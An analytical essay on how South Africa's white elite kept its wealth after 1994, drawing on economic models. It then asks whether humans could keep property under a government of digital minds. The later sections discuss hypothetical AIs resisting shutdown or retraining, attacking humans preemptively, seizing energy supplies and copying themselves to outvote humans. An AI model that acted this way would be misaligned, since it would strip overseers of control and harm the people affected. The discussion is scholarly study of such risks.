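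These figures suggest that capital flight was a greater danger than higher imports. IMF staff expected South Africa to run a current account surplus of about 1.5 percent of GDP in 1993. If a new government had spent another 4 percent of GDP and a fifth of it had gone on imports, the surplus would have shrunk by 0.8 percent of GDP, which the country could have managed. But investors were already taking out more than twice the surplus, and if fear had led them to double that outflow, the reserves would have run out within months.

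Bond rejects this defence of the ANC. He argues in The Conversation that concern for stability did not really constrain its leaders, since their deals led to half a dozen currency crashes between 1996 and 2009. He thinks they were complying with world economic orthodoxy after losing their sponsors in Moscow, and he wants tougher exchange controls to keep capital in the country. He is right that complying did not bring stability. But the currency crashed several times even though investors approved of the government, and it might well have crashed sooner if they had feared it.

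His case for controls is better than it sounds, because they were already in force in 1994 and the new government would not have had to impose them. Under the financial rand system, for example, foreign investors could normally sell their South African assets only to other foreigners, so their sales did not drain the reserves. However, money can still leave the country despite controls. An exporter can understate the price of a shipment and leave the difference in a foreign account, or an importer can pay early.

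Seeraj Mohamed and Kade Finnoff estimated capital flight from South Africa by adding up the foreign money the country was known to have received, subtracting its known uses, and correcting the remainder for false trade invoices. Their estimates averaged 5.4 percent of GDP a year from 1980 to 1993 and 9.2 percent from 1994 to 2000. Sam Ashman, Ben Fine and Susan Newman later put the average for 2001 to 2007 at about 12 percent.

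The method counts every error in the official statistics as flight, and trade records are especially unreliable for a country that exports so much gold, so the estimated levels may be much too high. The rise is still interesting because it came under a government that was relaxing controls and trying to please investors. Foreigners were bringing money in during most of those years, so the reserves could grow while South Africans moved their own money out. If the estimates are even roughly right, capital flight continued despite the controls of the 1980s, and removing them did not persuade wealthy South Africans to keep their money at home.

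Owners reacted differently to different kinds of redistribution. The leaked mining charter of 2002 frightened investors. But the number of people receiving social grants rose from about three million in the late 1990s to more than twelve million by 2007, and foreign investors kept buying South African bonds. By then the debt ratio was falling and tax revenue was growing, so the same expansion would have been harder in 1994. Still, the expansion suggests that a government could give poor people much more cash without frightening investors, provided it paid for the grants from taxes and left ownership alone.

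Zimbabwe gives some idea of the damage that seizing property outright could do. From 2000 its government seized most of the country's roughly 4,000 white-owned commercial farms. The tobacco crop fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to about 48 million in 2008, and the economy shrank by more than 40 percent over roughly the same years. Drought, the loss of foreign credit and the government's reckless printing of money also did great damage, so the seizures cannot account for the whole collapse. Small farmers later brought tobacco production back to its old level, but it took them well over a decade. In 2020 the government also agreed to pay the former owners $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, which it could not afford. This is a warning about Bond's programme more than Terreblanche's, because Terreblanche's half-percent tax would not stop farmers from planting crops.

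### How an elite can outspend the vote

The rich have stayed rich after losing political control in other places besides South Africa. After the American Civil War, the South abolished slavery but kept its large plantations and poorly paid black workers. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006, final version 2008) models how this can happen. It distinguishes de jure power, which the law gives people through institutions such as the vote, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. In the model, an elite that loses de jure power can spend money to gain more de facto power.

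The model has a small group of landowners and a large population of workers. Each year one side controls policy. Landowners in control hold wages down and choose a nondemocratic government for the next year, while workers in control choose competitive wages and democracy. The workers are too numerous to organise by each contributing a share, so their strength varies by chance. The landowners can spend money on lobbying, bribery or armed force.

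If each landowner spends θ, the two sides' power is:

Landowners: φMθ

Workers: ω without democracy, ω + η with it

φ is the power that one unit of spending buys, ω is the workers' unpredictable strength, and η is the advantage the vote gives them. The landowners win if their total is at least as large as the workers'.

A landowner compares the cost of spending one more unit, which is 1, with what it brings him. The benefit is the increase in the landowners' chance of winning, multiplied by his prize, B. The prize consists of his extra income from low wages this year and the value to him of avoiding democracy next year. If f(x) is the probability density of the workers' strength at x, which measures how likely it is that a little extra spending will tip the balance, each landowner stops spending where:

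Without democracy: φ × f(φMθₙ) × B = 1

With democracy: φ × f(φMθ_d − η) × B = 1

The prize is the same in both cases, because whoever wins sets this year's wages and next year's form of government. The two conditions can therefore hold only if f has the same value in both, and given the model's assumptions about the shape of f, this means that φMθₙ = φMθ_d − η. Rearranged:

θ_d = θₙ + η / (φM)

In a democracy, the landowners together buy exactly enough extra power to offset the power that the vote gives workers. Suppose ten landowners each spend 5, with φ equal to 1. Their power is 50, and they win whenever the workers' strength, ω, is 50 or less. If democracy gives the workers an extra 20, each landowner spends 7. The landowners then have 70 and the workers have ω + 20, so the landowners still win whenever ω is 50 or less. Democracy costs each landowner 2 a year but leaves the chance of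 low wages unchanged, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

One surprising implication is that, within limits, a stronger vote makes the landowners more likely to win. Democracy would force them to spend more in future, so they try harder now to avoid it. Less surprisingly, they also spend more when they have more to gain from control, and less when there are more of them, because each then gets a smaller share of the benefit and is more tempted to let the others pay.

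### When the vote makes a difference

Exact invariance holds only if the model assumes that the vote adds a fixed amount to the workers' power, that each unit of spending buys the same amount of influence, and that influence costs the same under both kinds of government. The landowners recover only part of what they lost if democracy makes bribery riskier or disbands private armies, or if the workers' reforms are hard to reverse in the short run. In those cases, a country that is democratic this year is more likely to be democratic, and to have better wages, next year.

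The landowners may also give up. If η is so large that they would lose even when the workers are at their weakest unless they spent something, a small contribution by one landowner changes nothing, so none has a reason to contribute alone. In this equilibrium, democracy is permanent. But an equilibrium in which the landowners keep fighting may also exist, so the outcome can depend on what each landowner expects the others to do.

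Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a country where it is harder to abolish democracy than to change economic policy. Elections continue, but the landowners usually get the economic rules they want. They call this captured democracy, and it is the version closest to Terreblanche's account.

South Africa partly fits this. Six groups controlled most of the stock market in 1991, so M was small, and wealth has stayed concentrated. But nobody can check how much companies spent on influence, because parties did not have to disclose their private donors until 2021.

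The model explains its own subject, the repression of labour, much less well. South Africa legalised black trade unions in 1979 and abolished the pass laws, which controlled where Africans could live and work, in 1986, years before Africans could vote. Under democracy, the new Parliament strengthened workers' rights in 1995, and government spending on poor black South Africans rose a great deal. These later changes would not have happened if the vote had made no difference, so the evidence supports at most a partial offset of the vote's effects.

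Acemoglu and Robinson's argument also leaves out owners who can move their capital abroad. Their landowners cannot move their land, so they have to stay and fight for influence, but Anglo American could move its listing and future investments overseas. An owner who can leave may not need to spend anything on politicians, because ministers can foresee how he would respond to their policies.

### A province as a hostage

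Inman and Rubinfeld (2012), in *Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition*, model how the constitution itself could protect the elite. In their model, the majority controls the national government and sets taxes, while the old elite controls at least one province, which runs schools, clinics and other services for many poor people. The province can cut services to its poor residents if the national government taxes the rich too heavily, and the national government can raise taxes if the province neglects the poor.

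In a single year both sides would do their worst. The national government would tax heavily because it could, and the province would spend as little as possible on the poor. But the two meet again every year, which makes restraint worthwhile. In a simplified version, let G be what the majority gains in one year by suddenly raising taxes to the maximum, and L what it loses in each later year once the province retaliates. If the majority values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, it holds back when:

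G ≤ L × δ / (1 − δ)

Suppose the majority would gain G = 10 by raising taxes now but lose L = 2 in every later period, and values each period at δ = 0.9 times the one before. The future loss is then worth 18, more than the gain, so the majority leaves taxes alone. If people are poorer or angrier and δ is 0.8, the loss is worth only 8, and the majority raises taxes now. The elite will agree to democracy only if it expects the majority to leave taxes alone and prefers that outcome to continuing to rule under sanctions and unrest.

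Inman and Rubinfeld put South African figures into the model and found that the arrangement could be stable for plausible values of the majority's impatience and desire for redistribution. They were less confident about the arrangement's future under Zuma. This calibration shows that the mechanism could have protected white wealth, but one has to look at what the province and the national government were doing to find out whether it did.

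The Western Cape, where the National Party won a majority in 1994, is the obvious candidate for the hostage, but a weak one. It had about a tenth of the country's people, and most of its poor were Coloured voters, many of whom supported the National Party. Cutting their services would have hurt the party's own supporters at least as much as the ANC's. The province also depended on the national government for more than nine-tenths of its money. The constitution lets the national government take over functions from a province that fails in its duties, as happened in Limpopo in 2011. It also gives everyone rights to basic education and health care that the courts can enforce.

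Changes of government in the Western Cape provide a rough test of Inman and Rubinfeld's account, which implies that taxes on the rich should rise when the opposition has no province to use as a threat. The ANC joined the province's government in late 2001 and led it from 2004 until 2009, so the opposition had no such province in those years. Yet the top rate of income tax fell from 42 to 40 percent, and company tax fell from 30 to 28 percent. The Democratic Alliance, the party most white voters supported, took the province back in 2009, and the top rate of income tax then rose to 41 percent in 2015 and 45 percent in 2017.

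The ANC may have held back on taxes before 2009 because it expected to lose the province again, and the later increases had a lot to do with rising debt. But in both periods taxes moved in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. Provincial power may have reassured white politicians in 1993, when they had to decide whether to accept majority rule, but there is little sign that it limited taxes afterwards.

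### Constraint and betrayal

Neither model involves a secret agreement about economic policy. Capital flight does not require one either, and there is better evidence for it in South Africa than for either model. Any of these mechanisms, if strong enough, would have kept the country's wealth concentrated without such an agreement.

This supports the structural version of the critique, but it does not clear the business leaders whom Terreblanche accuses. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite survives by lobbying and bribing, and private dinners with the country's future president are a good example of what they mean by de facto power. But under their model, owners who can influence each decision as it comes up do not need the ANC to promise anything in advance.

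The constraints of late 1993 weaken the charge of betrayal more. ANC leaders faced reserves that would last only a few weeks, investors who were already leaving, a state that could not yet spend its budget, and a war they were trying to prevent. Leaders entirely loyal to the poor could have responded by setting MERG's report aside, or by trying the parts of it that taxes would pay for.

The critics' case is stronger against what the ANC did later, once it could safely redistribute more. By April 2003 public debt was falling and the Reserve Bank had almost cleared the foreign-currency commitments it had inherited. Apartheid's army was no longer a threat. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission had recommended paying each recognised victim roughly R17,000 to R23,000 a year for six years. Mbeki offered a single payment of R30,000, and in the same speech he rejected the corporate levy that could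 have paid for the rest.

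## Could a human minority keep its resources after losing political control?

Humans could probably keep much of their property for a time under a government of digital minds, meaning AI systems or other software that might have interests, rights or political power. But they would have less protection than white South Africans had after 1994, because a digital majority might need nothing that humans could offer. Even if nobody seized their property, humans would probably end up owning a small share of a much larger economy.

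South Africa is a useful precedent because its white property owners lost control of the state to people who already lived under the same property law, and still kept most of what they owned. Applying this precedent to a government of digital minds is speculative, since nobody has lived under one.

Six things may have protected white wealth. The new government needed white South Africans' skills, taxes and investment. Owners could move their money abroad. Black leaders could become owners themselves. Courts enforced property rights. Foreign investors and lenders punished governments that seized assets, and a seizure would have frightened other property owners in South Africa.

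### Would humans still have anything to sell?

The ANC could not have run South Africa's economy in 1994 without white engineers, managers and farmers, but digital minds that did every job better than humans would lose little by dismissing their human staff. They also would not depend on human taxpayers in the same way, because a person who lives on dividends pays tax out of a company's earnings, and the company could earn just as much if the government owned the shares.

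Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein think humans and AIs could still have good reasons to trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Without such rights, a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so the AI has a reason to resist and humans have a reason to strike first.

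In their model, a side that attacks while the other does nothing gets 5,000, and its victim gets nothing. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had. Contracts also let them trade for as long as neither attacks, and each completed trade gives each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

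Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of the model and say that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only up to a point. If each side values the next trade at a fraction δ of the present one, an endless series of trades is worth:

3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a trade every day, anyone who values next year at more than about 80 percent of this year will prefer to keep trading. If there is only one trade a year, even slight impatience makes an attack more attractive, however long trading could continue.

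The result also requires that neither side know when trade will end. If both knew the date of the last trade, each would gain by attacking just before it, so each would want to attack a little earlier than the other. An AI that could predict when human work would become worthless would have this incentive. Even when trade is the best outcome for both sides, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so each has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help show that humans intended to cooperate.

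They use comparative advantage to explain what humans could sell to a more capable mind. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because her half-hour is worth $500. Likewise, an AI that wanted to spend all its computing time finding prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do that work better itself.

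Whether humans could keep their resources depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips can hire humans, who do not need chips to live, but an AI short of energy competes with humans for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might instead solve its energy problem, for example with fusion reactors, but concede that AI rights will not keep humans safe if humans have nothing left to offer.

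The destruction war causes gives humans some further protection. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent from a war, so any division that gives both more than that is better than fighting. This protection is weaker if AIs are much stronger. If the AIs would win 95 wars in 100, they could expect 76 percent from fighting, and they would prefer peace only if humans held less than 24 percent. Humans who owned 60 percent would have to give up more than half of it to make peace worthwhile for the AIs.

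### Moving away, new owners and the courts

Anglo American could move its listing to London because the ANC did not govern London. Humans could move their wealth in a similar way only if people still ruled some territories, or if several digital governments competed for investment. They would also find it hard to move the most valuable assets, such as mines, power stations and data centres. In South Africa the owners of capital were more mobile than the new majority, but a digital majority would be more mobile than human owners because software can move between data centres.

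Black economic empowerment gave some ANC leaders a stake in high share prices. Property rights for AIs could give digital leaders a similar stake. But the ANC's leaders had to buy on credit from white owners, whereas digital minds that earned wages could use them to buy or build their own assets. They would want their own property to be secure, but they might not care whether human property was.

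South Africa requires a two-thirds majority to change its property clause. A rule like this would restrain digital voters much less if every copy of a program could vote, because they could reach two-thirds very quickly by copying themselves. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs an unrestricted right to reproduce, partly because AIs could soon outnumber humans by a huge margin. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their orders, and under a digital government those officials might be digital minds.

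The ANC did not change the property clause even when it had the votes to do so, so the law was not its only restraint. It also had to consider foreign investors. Digital minds would face similar pressure only if others outside their control, such as rival digital governments, chose to punish them for taking human property. Those others might do so if they thought the seizure threatened their own property.

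### Would seizure frighten other owners?

In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who share a world with far more capable robots should worry less about the robots' values than about living under the same law. He compared these people to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and mainly need neighbours who respect property. He thought humans could live comfortably on what they owned if robots settled disputes among themselves under the same law that protected humans.

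Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why the robots might keep to that law. His main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks the main reason they do not is that everyone else would fear losing their own property next, so people would work and invest less and the whole country would become poorer.

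Assadi applies the same reasoning to AIs that own property, arguing that they would leave human property alone because taking it would make their own less secure. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires humans to have something to trade in the long run, but Assadi's is meant to work even if humans live entirely on income from what they own.

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry, requisition crops and abolish private trade. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war caused some of that damage. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people who were using it to produce food and goods, so output would have fallen even if the seizures had frightened nobody else. The episode is therefore weak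 evidence about a government that takes property only from people who produce nothing.

Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, bases his main objection on this difference. He suggests that AIs could exclude only those who do no useful work. An AI that was still productive would have no reason to fear for its property, because the others would need it.

Assadi replies that every AI may become obsolete. Suppose a weak type of AI earns money for twenty years and is then replaced by a better one. Like the humans, it still has savings but is no longer productive. If it had helped to establish that unproductive owners lose their property, it would now lose its own. AIs that expected this would want to protect such owners from the beginning.

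Filan finds it plausible that AI progress would continue in this way, but says that owners might be able to upgrade an AI indefinitely, or that progress might eventually stop. Assadi answers that humans might be able to upgrade themselves too. He also thinks that even AIs at no risk of becoming obsolete would depend on others that were at risk. If the strongest AIs did 60 percent of the work and robbed the humans, the weaker AIs that did the other 40 percent might go on strike. Filan objects that the strongest could take the strikers' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi says the strikers could destroy the computers first. They agree that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to protect the computers.

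South African history supports Filan's objection. The Native Land Act did not scare white owners, and neither did the government's forced removal of more than three million people from their homes between 1960 and the early 1980s. Companies kept investing, and the economy grew fast in the 1960s. The law made it clear whose property was at risk, so everyone else could feel safe. Digital minds could draw an equally clear line between software and people.

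Assadi accepts that a system in which only AIs have property rights could replace the present one, but he doubts that AIs would choose it. He argues that most divisions between groups do not end in war, and that AIs could just as easily form alliances that included humans against other alliances. He thinks the division between AIs and humans would become dangerous mainly if humans denied all AIs their rights, because AIs would then share a grievance.

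Assadi's argument would fail if a single AI became so powerful that it needed no partners, or if AIs cooperated so perfectly that they no longer needed property rules. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without more chips, at 5 to 10 percent. He told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 percent even if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so he has a professional interest in a future with many capable AIs.

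He also uses conquests to show that stronger groups seldom take everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. But the new rulers left local elites in place largely because those elites made the country easier to govern. Humans might not be useful in that way.

Assadi's account of the Cherokees is more worrying for human owners than he intends, because even on his view a stronger group can have good economic reasons to take most of what a weaker one owns. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and to give up most of the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks they might have needed only a tenth of their land, and that Jefferson's policy made economic sense, whether or not it was just. He considers Andrew Jackson's later removal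 of the Cherokees irrational, because it left other tribes with little reason to trust the United States.

### A larger fortune and a smaller share

Humans could keep everything they owned and still lose their place in the economy. Suppose they own all wealth at the start, and that their wealth grows by 3 percent a year while total wealth grows by 10 percent. After 50 years:

Human wealth: 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 4.4 times its starting value

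Total wealth: 1.10⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times its starting value

Human share: 4.4 / 117 ≈ 4 percent

Even if nobody took anything from humans, their wealth could grow more slowly than other wealth because people without wages would have to live on their returns. If their assets earned 10 percent a year and they spent 7 percent of their wealth, it would grow by 3 percent. Digital minds with lower living costs could reinvest more of what they earned. In a much milder version of this, white South Africans' incomes rose after 1994 but their share of total income fell.

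Europe's landed aristocracies also lost their share of national wealth, in most cases without losing their land by force. Farmland fell from more than half of British wealth around 1700 to less than a tenth by 1914. The great landowners had plenty of money to invest in factories and railways, but much of the growth came from new firms they did not own. Many of these firms started small and grew by reinvesting their profits, so their founders did not have to sell large stakes to families with older fortunes.

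Human investors could have the same trouble in a digital economy. They could invest in every company on the stock exchange and still miss the private firms that AIs founded and financed themselves. AI managers would also know more about a new business than its human shareholders did, and could keep some of the gains for themselves. If these losses moved 5 percent of the humans' remaining share of the economy to new owners each year, the humans would have about 8 percent of their original share left after 50 years.

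Some aristocrats did very well, however, because they owned coal or land in growing cities. Humans begin with a similar advantage, since they own the chip factories and data centres that AIs need. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect such physical capital to become the main limit on growth once AI can do all essential work. In their model, nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots, and very little goes to workers or the owners of AI software.

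If AIs can own capital too, the human advantage does not last. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AIs respect human property while both sides accumulate capital. The human part grows slowly, and its share approaches zero. They warn that on a finite planet the two economies may then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and sufficiently capable AIs may stop respecting human property. The AIs would then decide human incomes, which could be zero. They note that the conflict might not arise if the AI economy operated entirely in space.

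Even without a conflict, humans could be priced out of scarce resources. If the price of farmland rose as fast as the economy in the example above, the humans' fortune, though 4.4 times larger, would buy only about 4 percent as much land as it could at the start. Food and electricity might become unaffordable even for people who had never lost any money. A family that already owned its farm would not have to pay the higher price, but digital minds would want the farm more every year.

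Secure property also wouldn't help most people much, because they own so little. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates that the Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If AIs respected human property perfectly, large shareholders would keep their fortunes, but people who had lived on wages would need support from richer humans or from a digital government.

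### Taxes instead of seizure

A digital government could also reduce human wealth gradually through taxes. Elected governments did this to Europe's landowners. Britain, for example, raised its top rate of estate duty from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 without confiscating the great estates.

The table shows what an annual wealth tax would do in the earlier example if it lowered the growth rate of human wealth by the full tax rate and people did not cut their spending.

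| Annual tax on human wealth | Human wealth after 50 years (start = 1) | Human share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.7% |
| 0.5% | 3.4 | 2.9% |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.4% |
| 4% | 0.6 | 0.5% |

The lowest wealth tax rate, which Terreblanche proposed in 1997, would leave humans much richer than they were at the start. At 4 percent a year, they would lose two-fifths of their original wealth, even though no one had seized their houses or shares.

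Much of Assadi's argument does not apply to taxes. A tax that applies to everyone can fall mainly on humans without making AI owners think they will be robbed next. Digital voters who owned mostly chips and software could set a high tax on land and a low one on computing. A land tax would be especially attractive because even a heavy one does not reduce the amount of land.

Salib and Goldstein offer some reassurance when discussing AIs without the vote. Foreign companies and resident foreigners often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the government would lose the benefits of trading with them. Humans under a digital government could rely on this restraint only while they still had something to trade or could take their wealth elsewhere.

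White South Africans could pay heavy taxes and keep their assets partly because many of them had salaries. Humans without jobs would have to pay every tax out of the wealth they were trying to keep.

### Would human owners deserve to keep it?

Critics of South Africa's settlement say that white wealth lacked legitimacy because the law had prevented black people from competing for it. Digital minds could say something similar about human wealth. The law treats today's AI systems as property, so they cannot own anything, refuse work or keep what they earn. If AIs later proved to have interests that mattered morally, the profits humans had made from their work might look like the profits that mining companies made from black migrant workers.

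This complaint would be stronger against some kinds of property than others. A house built in 1990 was built without AI labour, but a fortune from a company whose AIs had done all the work for decades would be much harder to defend. South African law already makes similar distinctions, both in how courts set compensation and in the 1913 cut-off for land claims, and a digital government could choose its own cut-off date.

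Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues in online essays that AIs with sophisticated preferences should be free to own property, make contracts and choose their work. He does not think being human by itself gives people a stronger moral claim. He also expects AIs with these freedoms would usually find trade a better way than violence to get what they wanted. If he is right, a peaceful fall in the human share of wealth would not in itself be an injustice, just as the fall in white South Africans' share of income after apartheid was not an injustice.

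Digital minds in power would decide for themselves whether they have interests, so human uncertainty about the question would not protect human property. People often raise that uncertainty in reply, and it is a good reason for humans to be cautious now. Salib and Goldstein say it is hard to determine whether AIs will have welfare or what it would consist of, and they defend AI rights as a way to keep humans safe.

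Humans could also reply that they need their property more than white South Africans needed theirs. After 1994 a white family that lost its savings could still find work, vote and use public hospitals. Humans who could no longer earn a living might starve if they lost everything. This is a strong argument for leaving every person enough to live on, but not for preserving billion-dollar fortunes.

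Paying AIs for their work before they had political power would weaken their later complaint. But as Filan pointed out on AXRP, companies would have little reason to build expensive AIs that kept all their wages. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to want to hand over most or all of their wages. A later digital majority might well say that this was not real consent, because the companies had chosen what the AIs would want. Assadi also suggests that a company could take a limited stake in each AI's earnings. That would be easier to defend, since the AIs would have their own savings and the company's claim would be limited.
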